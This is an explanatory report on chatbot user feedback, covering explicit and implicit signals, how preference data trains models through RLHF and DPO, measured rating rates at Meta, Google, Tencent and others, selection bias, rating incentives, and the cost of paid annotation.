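# User feedback for chatbots: why ratings are scarce, what annotation costs, and what behavioural data is worth

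## What counts as feedback and how a language model learns from it

User feedback on a chatbot is evidence of how well a response served the user. Developers use it to choose between versions of the chatbot and to train the language model that writes its responses. Search engines, video services and online shops collected similar evidence long before chatbots existed.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email declining a wedding invitation and gets four stiff paragraphs. They might press the thumbs-down button under the response, type "no, I meant something short", copy only the second paragraph into their mail program, or close the tab.

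Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose through a rating control, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a choice between two responses. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction that a developer infers from behaviour that had another purpose, such as copying a paragraph or closing a tab. It is harder to interpret because the user wasn't trying to rate the response. Copying looks like approval, but the user may be about to rewrite every sentence, and people close a tab both when they have what they need and when they have given up.

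"No, I meant something short" fits neither category well. It is a judgement, but the user made it unprompted, within the conversation, and mainly to get a better email. Such comments on the last response are verbal feedback. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted them into five types. The user may praise the response ("Thank you!"), point out an error ("That's incorrect"), point it out and supply the correction ("No, I wanted..."), ask for something the response should have contained, or rephrase the original request. Of the 101 cases they labelled by hand in a public collection of chats, only 9 were praise. They did not find this surprising, since correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer and thanking it will not. A bare rephrasing, with no remark about the earlier response, belongs with implicit feedback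 because the user is only asking again.

Researchers define explicit and implicit feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call all five types explicit because the signal is in the text. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopted the same five types but called them implicit, in contrast to feedback that a developer asks for directly. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe heart reactions as "implicit" signals, although a user has to hold a finger on the message and select the heart. That is a deliberate judgement made through a rating control, so it counts as explicit feedback in the rest of this report. The labels matter most when comparing results, because "implicit feedback improved the model" may refer to clicks in one paper and to hearts in another.

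### From judgements to a trained model

A language model first learns from large amounts of web text. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers use human judgements in a later stage called post-training.

Human judgments usually enter training as preference comparisons, which record that a person judged one of two responses to the same prompt (the user's request) to be better. The method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. A typical answer took three to five seconds. In some domains people found comparing easier than giving a numerical score, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

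OpenAI applied the approach to general instruction-following with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking saves time because one ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

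A thumbs up or down rates a single response and doesn't show whether another would have been better. Developers can still train a model on it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) mentions algorithms designed for such ratings, but describes comparisons between responses as the common practice.

People cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgements. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and produces a single number, the score r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to people's choices:

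P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the four-paragraph email a score of 0.5 and a two-sentence version a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks the shorter email. Scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

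Developers train the reward model on recorded comparisons, adjusting it to give higher probability to the choices people made. The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. In the example, the error is 0.31 if the annotator picked the short email and 1.31 if they picked the long one, so a choice the model rated less probable changes it more. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their reward models on contractors whose comparisons were left out of training. The models predicted these contractors' choices 70% of the time, compared with 72% for contractors in the training groups. Because the contractors often disagreed among themselves, the models probably could not have done much better.

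Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a substitute for the annotators. For InstructGPT, the language model first learned to imitate answers written by contractors. It then generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developers subtracted from each score a penalty that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point, because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from. The contractors preferred the responses of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

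Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the mathematical solution to the RLHF problem and rearranged it, so that the reward appears in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

r(response) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

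Here β sets how strongly the method penalises drift. The last term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This saves computing and engineering work but does not reduce the need for annotation, since DPO uses the same pairs.

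The judges in either method don't have to be users. Most InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the responses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor reading only the prompt could mistake what the customer wanted. Some post-training does not depend on human judgement. In mathematics, for instance, a program can often check the answer, and Lambert describes training on such answers as the newest part of the process. Preference training is still important for style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

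It is less clear how much verbal feedback can contribute. Liu and colleagues took complaints from real conversations, had a stronger model write responses that addressed them, and trained on the results. This helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks. They also found that some praise came from users encouraging a model to go along with harmful requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the disappointment to faulty evaluation. They planted errors in good responses and asked two models to revise them, with and without a comment from a simulated user. The smaller model fixed 78% of the errors with the comment and 43% without it; the larger one fixed 96% and 86%. But when the larger model fixed an error only with the comment, a language model judge preferred the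 corrected revision just 55% of the time. Automated judging could therefore easily hide the value of a comment. The evidence from real users is weaker. Comments from actual conversations produced gains of similar size, but the automated check on whether those revisions had fixed the problem agreed with a human annotator only slightly better than chance.

### Comparing versions of a product

Developers also use feedback to find out whether a change improved a product. The standard method is the A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares what they do. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be luck is an effect of the version. If a company instead offered a new chatbot to volunteers and found that they used it more, the reason might be that volunteers are keener users.

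The same design works with more than two groups. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta's chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each, and measured how often users left heart reactions. Unlike a preference comparison, in which one person sees both responses and chooses, an A/B test normally shows each user one version and doesn't require them to judge anything. The company can count purchases, or how many people come back the next day.

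### Where the distinction comes from

The split between explicit and implicit feedback comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In a technique called relevance feedback, a searcher marks some of the first results as relevant, and the system uses the marks to improve the query. Kelly and Teevan surveyed the field in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* in 2003, when the technique was more than thirty years old. They identified a basic weakness in it, which is that marking documents is extra work and searchers often cannot see what they gain by it.

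Five years earlier, in 1998, Oard and Kim had asked in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* whether behaviour could replace ratings altogether in systems that recommend items to users. They too thought that the effort of rating put people off and left such systems short of data. They grouped the useful behaviours into examination (such as opening an item, spending time on it or buying it), retention (saving or printing it) and reference (forwarding it, quoting it, or cutting and pasting from it). Copying a paragraph out of a chatbot's email is in effect a form of reference.

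According to Kelly and Teevan, implicit measures require no extra effort from users and are available in large quantities, but researchers generally consider them less accurate than ratings. In one study they review, Morita and Shinoda (1994) had eight people read and rate about 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks. The readers spent longer on articles they found interesting, but saving and copying had no relation to interest. Eight readers are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that copying means approval.

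### The argument about scarcity and market power

Chatbot developers now have the problem that Oard and Kim described, and a common argument for the commercial value of implicit feedback starts from it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent version to motivate its work on mouse and eye movements. It argues that good preference data is expensive because users rarely rate responses, so developers have to buy judgements instead. Implicit feedback, it says, "has proven vital to the economic moats of Internet giants", meaning the advantages that protect them from competitors.

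These claims need different kinds of evidence, and one could be true while another is false. We can count how often users rate responses, but it is harder to show that the scarcity of ratings makes annotation expensive. If annotation is expensive because it takes the time of people qualified to judge a legal argument or a piece of code, it might stay expensive even if every user left ratings. The claim about moats concerns companies whose users click on ranked links and watch videos, and part of those companies' advantage may come from something other than data. It would extend to chatbots only if conversations produced similarly informative behaviour, and Chang and colleagues themselves note that clicks, perhaps the most important signal in search, barely exist in many chatbot products.

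## How often users rate chatbot responses

Explicit feedback in four products ranged from 0.1% to 2.5% of the items counted. Both what users could rate and what the researchers counted varied by product.

The lowest rate comes from Meta AI, where Han and colleagues compared the number of heart reactions with the number of chatbot messages. Hearts clustered in conversations where users were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly.

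*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. Each response has thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. The sample was 372 developers, chosen at random from those who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 responses, or roughly one rating for every two developers.

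*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with Tencent's Chinese-language assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found 65 clicks on the dislike button. The users had all volunteered to let the company study their logs, so they may rate responses more often than other users do.

The highest rate comes from OpenAIReview (not an OpenAI product), a public website that uses a language model to comment on research papers. The site isn't quite a chatbot, but users can like or dislike each comment in much the same way. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports 690 votes on 27,587 comments.

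| Product | Period | Feedback counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Not given (published July 2025) | Hearts | About 0.1% of messages |
| Google's Cider Chat | 10 March to 11 May 2025 | Thumbs up and down | 0.6% of turns, or 2% of conversations |
| Tencent's assistant | January to March 2026 (benchmark data) | Dislikes | 0.16% of sessions |
| OpenAIReview | Thirteen weeks | Likes and dislikes | 2.5% of comments |

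### Why the rates are hard to compare

The two Google figures are based on the same 200 or so ratings. Conversations averaged 5.7 turns, so users had several chances to leave a rating in each one, and the rate per conversation is about three times the rate per turn. Tencent's figure is per session. If its sessions were about as long as Google's conversations, users disliked about 0.03% of responses.

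The Tencent figure also leaves out likes, which may be much more common than dislikes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 563,612 thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, of which 79.8% were positive. With the same mix, Tencent's likes and dislikes together would come to about 0.8% of sessions, five times the figure in the table. But the mix varies between products, and on OpenAIReview 59% of votes were likes. Meta's figure covers hearts but not the thumbs up and down that Meta AI also offers, so the total rate of explicit feedback there must be higher than 0.1%, though Han and colleagues do not say by how much.

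OpenAIReview's 2.5% looks high partly because users vote on individual comments, and the site produces about 20 for each paper. The 690 votes came from 1,360 reviews, or about one vote for every two reviews, and a few keen users could have cast many of them. Users also marked comments as resolved 1,348 times, almost twice as often as they voted. Marking a comment as resolved helps an author keep track of revisions, so it is closer to implicit feedback than to a rating.

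The share of users who rate anything is a separate measure, and it depends on how long the study lasts. Someone who rates one response in a thousand will count as a non-rater for months, then as a rater from the first rating onward. In the Google sample, ratings appeared in about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers (32%) rated anything in nine weeks. The number is lower if some developers rated in more than one conversation.

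Surveys that ask whether people have *ever* rated a response get much higher numbers. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had given a thumbs up or down. Of those 400 people, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are hard to reconcile with logs from other products, but the choice of participants explains part of the difference. Cooper and Zafiroglu were mainly interested in people who had given feedback, advertised on forums for active ChatGPT users, and screened the paid participants with a question about submitting feedback. They warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general. People may also misremember how often they give ratings. A rate from OpenAI's logs would be much better evidence, but Cooper and Zafiroglu note that even the number of ChatGPT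 users who have submitted feedback is not freely available.

### Where "1–3% of users" comes from

Chang and colleagues base their argument about scarcity on the figure that only 1–3% of users provide feedback such as a thumbs up or down. This figure doesn't come from any of the measurements above. They cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models on signs of dissatisfaction in conversations. Wang and colleagues did not measure the rate either. Their only reference at that point is a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa, published by the software vendor Nebuly. They cite it for the remark that most users are "passive consumers" and give the number afterwards, so it isn't clear that the number comes from the post. Neither paper names a product, a sample or a period for the figure.

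Sources also differ in whether they report feedback as a share of users or of interactions. *Feedback Collection UX*, a guide by Miguelañez on the website of the vendor Latitude, puts explicit feedback at 1–3% of interactions. Suppose 100 people each receive 100 responses, and two of them rate one response each. Then 2% of users have given feedback, but on only 0.02% of responses.

The 1–3% figure is best treated as an unverified estimate. It may be about right for some product over some period, and the measured rates support the claim that most responses go unrated. But it shouldn't be used to calculate how much feedback a chatbot will collect.

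### A small share can be a large number

A company can collect many ratings even when users rarely give them. Hong and colleagues found only 65 dislikes in their 40,000 sessions with Tencent's assistant, but they later drew 17,106 rated examples from a single month, May 2026, to train a model to predict users' ratings. Half of them (8,559) were negative. If users were still clicking dislike at the earlier rate, it would take about 5.3 million sessions to produce that many. A researcher would find it hard to get that many sessions, but a product with millions of daily users would not.

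Anthropic's dataset is also large, but *Who's in Charge?* does not report how many responses went unrated, so the rating rate is unknown. The dataset contains almost exactly 42,857 ratings for every full month from October 2024 to October 2025, which matches a sample of 600,000 spread evenly over 14 months. Claude's users therefore probably left more ratings than the dataset contains, perhaps many more.

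*Who's in Charge?* assumes that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and calls this conservative given an estimate of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. At that volume, if users rated 0.1% of responses, the chatbot would receive 100,000 ratings a day even with only one response per conversation. With 5.7 responses per conversation, as at Google, it would receive 570,000.

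Han and colleagues trained their reward model on 1 million examples, 10% of which had received a heart, so they needed at most 100,000 hearts. At Meta's rate of about one heart per 1,000 messages, that takes about 100 million messages. The hypothetical chatbot would collect that many hearts in a day or less.

The first step of the scarcity argument is right that users rate a small share of responses, but for the biggest companies a small share can still be a large number of ratings. Their problem is more likely to be how useful those ratings are. A thumbs up carries less information than a preference comparison, and the users who give a thumbs up may not be typical.

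### How many responses a test needs

Low rates also make it slow to find out whether a change to a chatbot worked. Suppose a developer runs an A/B test and wants to know whether the new version changes the share of responses that get a heart. A common rule of thumb for the number of responses needed per version is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual rate and d is the smallest difference the developer wants to be able to detect.

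The factor of 16 comes from two conventions. Chance typically makes the measured rates of two equally good versions differ by about √(2p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of the difference. Researchers usually want no more than a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, so they ignore differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d, which adds a margin of 0.84 standard errors. So d has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

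Hearts appear on 0.1% of responses, so a 10% relative change would move the rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, making d 0.0001. The formula gives about 1.6 million responses per version. Nam and colleagues found that a language model could detect positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of developers' messages, usually because the developer was complaining about the previous response. Detecting a 10% relative change in a signal that common requires only about 18,000 responses per version.

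| Rate of the signal | Responses per version to detect a 10% change | Signals among those responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (hearts, Meta AI) | 1,600,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.6% (thumbs, Cider Chat) | 265,000 | 1,590 |
| 2.5% (votes, OpenAIReview) | 62,000 | 1,560 |
| 8% (sentiment, Cider Chat) | 18,000 | 1,470 |

The last column hardly changes. A developer needs roughly 1,500 ratings or other signals per version to detect a 10% change, whatever the rate, but the rate determines how long it takes to collect them. Detecting a 5% change takes four times as many signals because d is squared.

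By the same formula, a test with 1 million prompts per version, the minimum in Meta's A/B test, could reliably detect a change of about 13% or more in the rate of heart reactions. A 5% improvement would probably have gone unnoticed.

The 372 developers at Google sent about 36,000 messages in nine weeks. If they were the only users, a test would take about two and a half years to detect a 10% change using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, compared with about nine weeks using sentiment.

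These figures understate how much data a test needs, perhaps considerably, because the formula treats every response as independent. An A/B test assigns whole users to a version, and some users leave hearts often while most never do. The comparison also overstates the advantage of sentiment, since a model that sometimes misreads messages will make a real difference between the versions harder to detect. Even so, sentiment is available for so many more responses than ratings are that it could be much less accurate and still give a faster answer.

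### Who is short of ratings

Small products get few ratings. At Meta's rate, a chatbot that gives 10,000 responses a day would get ten hearts a day. The company would need most of a year to detect a 10% change, and it would probably have replaced the underlying model by then.

Even large companies get few ratings on rare tasks. If a chatbot gives 100 million responses a day and one in a million concerns the treatment of a particular uncommon disease, it gives 100 such responses a day. At a 0.1% rating rate, one of them is rated every ten days, by a user who may not know whether the answer was medically correct. More traffic adds these ratings only slowly, and ratings on unrelated tasks, such as recipes and birthday poems, don't help.

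Learning one person's taste is harder still, because other people's ratings are only a partial substitute for that person's own. The developers in the Google sample averaged about 97 messages and half a rating each over nine weeks. That is about three ratings a year, too few to learn whether a developer prefers short explanations, let alone whether they prefer them only when the code is simple. At Meta's rate, someone who sent messages as often would leave one heart in almost two years.

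## Why most users do not rate, and how those who do differ

Rating a chatbot response takes a little time and attention, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. The developer gets another piece of data, and later users may get a slightly better model. The user who gave the rating already has their response, and the rating doesn't improve it.

Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else, and people who supply such goods voluntarily tend to supply too few. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *The Market for Evaluations*, applied this reasoning to product reviews. Reviewers ignore the benefit to their readers, so too few people write reviews.

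Let c be the effort of rating a response, b the benefit to the user who rates it, and v the average benefit to each of N other people. The user has a selfish reason to rate only if b > c. When everyone's benefit is counted, the rating is worth making if b + N × v > c. Suppose a rating takes three seconds, does nothing for the user, and improves the next model enough to save each of a million other people a ten-thousandth of a second. Those people save 100 seconds in total, more than the three spent rating, but the user is still three seconds worse off.

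Avery and colleagues were mainly concerned with the cost of trying a product. An early buyer may waste money on something that later buyers will know to avoid, so everyone would rather wait for someone else's review. They assume that writing the review takes no effort. Chatbot users can't wait for others to review a response written for them, and they usually read it anyway, so the only extra effort is in rating it. The low rating rates suggest that even this small effort puts people off when they get nothing in return, though some users have never noticed the rating buttons.

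Correcting a chatbot in words takes more effort than pressing a rating button, but it benefits the user immediately. This may be why Google's developers expressed sentiment in their messages far more often than they rated a response.

If users acted only out of self-interest, hardly any would rate responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 ChatGPT users who had submitted written comments through the feedback form why they did so. The leading motive was to contribute to AI development, well ahead of reporting a bug or commenting on their own use of the product. Respondents may have exaggerated their public spirit, but some users evidently give feedback to help others.

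### What stops people

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked respondents who had not used ChatGPT's feedback features for their reasons, and 78 answered.

| Reason for not giving feedback | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 (35%) |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 (27%) |
| Satisfied, and felt no need | 17 (22%) |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 (9%) |
| Other | 5 (6%) |
| Dissatisfied, but did not believe feedback would help | 1 (1%) |

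Only about a quarter cited a lack of time or interest, the reason the economic account most directly predicts. More (34 of the 78, or 44%) didn't know they could give feedback or didn't know how. The survey took place six months after ChatGPT's launch, so awareness may have grown since, but a more recent study found the same problem.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they use chatbots. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks. Several of these five had not realised they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT "never asked me to".

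Of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents who had noticed the controls and given feedback, 95% found it easy. This suggests that making the buttons more noticeable would help more than making them simpler, although the figure leaves out anyone who tried and gave up.

Users seldom find out what effect their feedback had. Only 17 of the 152 people who had written comments received any follow-up from OpenAI, although 15 of those 17 were satisfied with it. When asked whether OpenAI had addressed their reasons for commenting, nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed, perhaps because they could not tell.

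The survey offers little evidence that getting no response discourages people from rating. Only one of the 78 non-raters said they didn't rate because it seemed futile, and 79% of all respondents thought they were likely to give feedback in future. However, the futility option applied only to people who were also dissatisfied with ChatGPT, so it would have missed satisfied users who doubted that anyone reads the ratings.

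People often find a chatbot's response hard to rate because they asked the question without knowing the answer. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said of the chatbot that "out of five papers, it makes up one or two". Checking takes work, and another participant relied on "more of a gut check". A third sometimes didn't give feedback because they were still learning from the response.

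Yet 78% of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents were confident that they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT and submit feedback about them. The survey did not test whether they were right. If users are overconfident, this obstacle will reduce the accuracy of ratings more than their number, since a user who does not notice an invented citation may press thumbs up.

**Conversations that break down.** Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers to good feedback. Chatbots lose track of the task, make claims that users can't easily check, rarely ask what a vague comment means, and provide too much or too little information. The researchers studied comments in the conversation, not ratings, but what they found about frustrated users is relevant to both. Many repeat or rephrase the request. Others start a new chat, switch to a rival chatbot or finish the job themselves. One participant stopped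 giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Ratings don't capture the dissatisfaction of users who leave at that point.

**Privacy.** OpenAI and Anthropic both let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but rating a response creates an exception. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar exception and allow the company to use feedback without paying for it.

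According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a response, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It separates the conversation from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users of its business products rate.

A thumbs up on a recipe could therefore release what the user said about their divorce earlier in the same conversation. Removing the user's ID does not remove the names they typed. It is unclear how many people know about this, or how many it deters from rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu's list of reasons didn't include privacy, though some of the five people who chose "other" may have had it in mind. If privacy concerns do deter people, ratings will be scarcest in conversations about subjects like health and money, where a bad answer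 can do the most harm.

### Who does rate

Raters may differ from other users in how they use the product. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, frequent ChatGPT users were more likely to have given a thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak, and the first may only reflect that frequent users have more responses to rate.

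A more serious problem is that the decision to rate may depend on what the user thought of the response. If so, the ratings suffer from selection bias, meaning that the responses users rate differ systematically from those they don't. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Hu, Pavlou and Zhang found that 53% of the Amazon products they examined had ratings with two peaks, typically a large one near five stars and a smaller one near one star. The average of such ratings may describe almost nobody's experience. They attribute the two peaks to people with strong opinions wanting to brag or complain, while those with moderate opinions don't bother to rate.

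Suppose 80% of a chatbot's responses satisfy its users, who rate 0.1% of the satisfactory responses and 0.5% of the unsatisfactory ones. Out of 100,000 responses, the 80,000 satisfactory ones receive 80 ratings and the other 20,000 receive 100. Unsatisfactory responses therefore receive 100 of the 180 ratings, or 56%, although they make up only 20% of all responses.

The general formula is

negative ratings / positive ratings = (dissatisfied / satisfied) × (rating rate when dissatisfied / rating rate when satisfied)

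In the example this is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, or five negative ratings for every four positive ones. Collecting more ratings doesn't change this ratio. With 100 million responses, the company would have 180,000 ratings, and 56% of them would still be negative.

Ratings can also overrepresent satisfied users. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied eBay at a time when more than 99% of its feedback was positive. They used transactions in which one or both traders left no feedback to estimate how satisfied the silent traders were. They found that satisfied traders were more likely to leave feedback than dissatisfied ones, so trading was riskier than the ratings implied. One reason for dissatisfied traders to stay silent was that the other trader could retaliate with a bad rating.

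Chatbot users don't have to fear retaliation for a bad rating, but dissatisfied users have more useful options than pressing thumbs down, such as asking for a correction or going elsewhere. This may help explain why about 80% of the Claude ratings in *Who's in Charge?* were positive, while few of the comments that Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled were praise. The two samples come from different products, so the comparison is only suggestive.

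The Claude figure alone is weak evidence of how many responses were satisfactory. If users rate good and bad responses equally often, about 80% were satisfactory. If they are five times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, the share is about 95%. If they are twice as likely to rate a good one, it is about 66%.

This bias matters less when developers only want to compare two versions of a chatbot, because a constant bias affects both. But the comparison can mislead if the new version changes users' rating habits. In the worked example, suppose a new version ends its responses with a friendly line, and satisfied users become twice as likely to rate. Positive ratings rise from 80 to 160, while negative ratings stay at 100. The negative share drops from 56% to 38%, although the chatbot satisfies as many people as before.

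### Attempts to get more and better ratings

In 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up and a thumbs down, which take less thought. Todd Yellin, a product executive at the company, told reporters that thumbs had brought in 200% more ratings in a test, or three times as many. Netflix also presented thumbs as a way for members to improve their own recommendations, so members may have rated more because they expected to benefit as well as because rating was easier. Thumbs gave less detail than stars, and in 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs up for things people loved.

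Most chatbots already use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so they can't make rating easier by switching to them. Even if a chatbot tripled a rating rate of 0.1%, 99.7% of its responses would still go unrated.

Another approach is to ask users to choose between two responses. ChatGPT sometimes does this, as Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in May 2024. It can reduce selection bias, because the company decides when to ask and doesn't have to wait for someone with a strong opinion. But the user now has two responses to read, and someone in a hurry may click on the first. Making the choice compulsory wouldn't ensure that users compared the responses, and it wouldn't help those who can't tell which answer is correct.

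To improve the quality of comments, Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, an interface similar to ChatGPT's in which users could highlight and comment on passages, compare versions side by side, or open a panel with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty volunteers used FeedbackGPT for one writing task and ChatGPT for another, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
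|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback messages that were clearly expressed | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The software added highlighted passages to the user's message, which could explain part of the increase in length. Participants found it easier to give feedback with the new interface, but they did not rate the finished documents or their own productivity significantly higher. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of providing the right feedback still fell on them. All 20 participants were volunteers in a one-hour study, and people at work may be less willing to write longer comments if the result seems no better.

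Public comparison sites attract people who want to compare models. On LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one, after which the site reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes by January 2024. Visitors get free access to the models and the fun of finding out which one they preferred, so voting benefits them in a way that an ordinary thumbs up does not.

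The votes come from people who chose to visit such a site, and their prompts may differ from the ones people give a chatbot at work. A public ranking also gives developers a reason to pursue votes for their own sake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it should, because that score is probably partly due to luck.

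The most direct remedy is to pay people for ratings. Avery and colleagues proposed paying early evaluators with money from the people who benefit later. They showed that such a scheme can't always combine a balanced budget, the same charge to everyone for the same action and voluntary participation, although it can achieve any two of these. A chatbot company has an easier task because it benefits from the ratings itself. It could pay for them out of revenue, without balancing a budget among its users.

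Paying for ratings gives people a reason to click without thinking. Under the scheme that Avery and colleagues proposed, payment doesn't depend on what the evaluator reports, so evaluators have no financial incentive to lie or to think harder. Paying people to agree with one another would reward effort, but Avery and colleagues warn that it would also encourage collusion and make people reluctant to express unusual opinions.

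Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) devised a way around this. Their system uses each person's rating to predict how another rater will rate the same item, then pays the first person according to the prediction's accuracy. An honest rating earns the most on average if the other raters are honest too. But the system needs a second rater, and usually only one person sees the response in a private conversation.

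Yupp, a start-up that launched in June 2025 with $33 million in seed funding, paid users for feedback. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) describes a site that offered more than 500 models and showed users two or more responses to each prompt. Users earned credits for explaining which they liked, and better feedback earned more credits. They could spend the credits on further use of the models or exchange them for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Yupp hoped the combined judgements would be valuable to companies building models.

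Yupp announced its closure less than a year later. TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that the founder, Pankaj Gupta, blamed a lack of strong product-market fit, and that users had until 15 April 2026 to download their data. The closure does not show that people refused to rate for money or that their ratings were poor.

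## What paid preference annotation costs

Many developers buy preference comparisons through a vendor, which recruits and manages the annotators. The price of one usable comparison is roughly

price = k × w × (t + s) / (60 × a × (1 − g))

Here k is the number of annotators who judge the same pair of responses, w is their hourly pay, t is the number of minutes each spends reading and deciding, and s is the number of paid training minutes per comparison. The share of the work that the buyer accepts is a, and g is the vendor's gross margin, the share of the price it keeps after paying the annotators.

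An annotator might take about two minutes to read a casual question and two 200-word answers, while a lawyer might spend 20 minutes comparing two answers to a legal question, because the lawyer has to check whether the cases they cite exist.

The casual case uses $55 an hour, the midpoint of the $50 to $60 that Mercor, a leading vendor, offers in its job advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* for writing questions, answers and evaluation materials. For the legal case, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks adverts across many platforms, gives a median of $141 an hour on the best-paying platform for law in early December 2026. Mercor's gross margin was about a third in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The times and acceptance rates are assumptions.

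| | Casual answer | Legal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and judging | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Training per comparison | 0.2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $55 | $141 |
| Pay for one judgement | $2.02 | $51.70 |
| Share of work accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Pay per accepted judgement | $2.24 | $64.63 |
| Price with the vendor's margin | $3.36 | $96.94 |
| Price with three annotators | $10.08 | $290.81 |

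The legal comparison costs about 29 times as much as the casual one. Higher pay accounts for a factor of 2.6 and extra time for a factor of ten. Halving the lawyer's reading time, for instance by having software check the citations first, would save almost as much as finding a lawyer at half the rate.

Pay varies a lot. One casual judgement would cost $0.73 at $12 an hour, the lowest platform median for English-language work. One legal judgement would cost $275 at $400 an hour, the top rate that recruiters advertise for attorneys.

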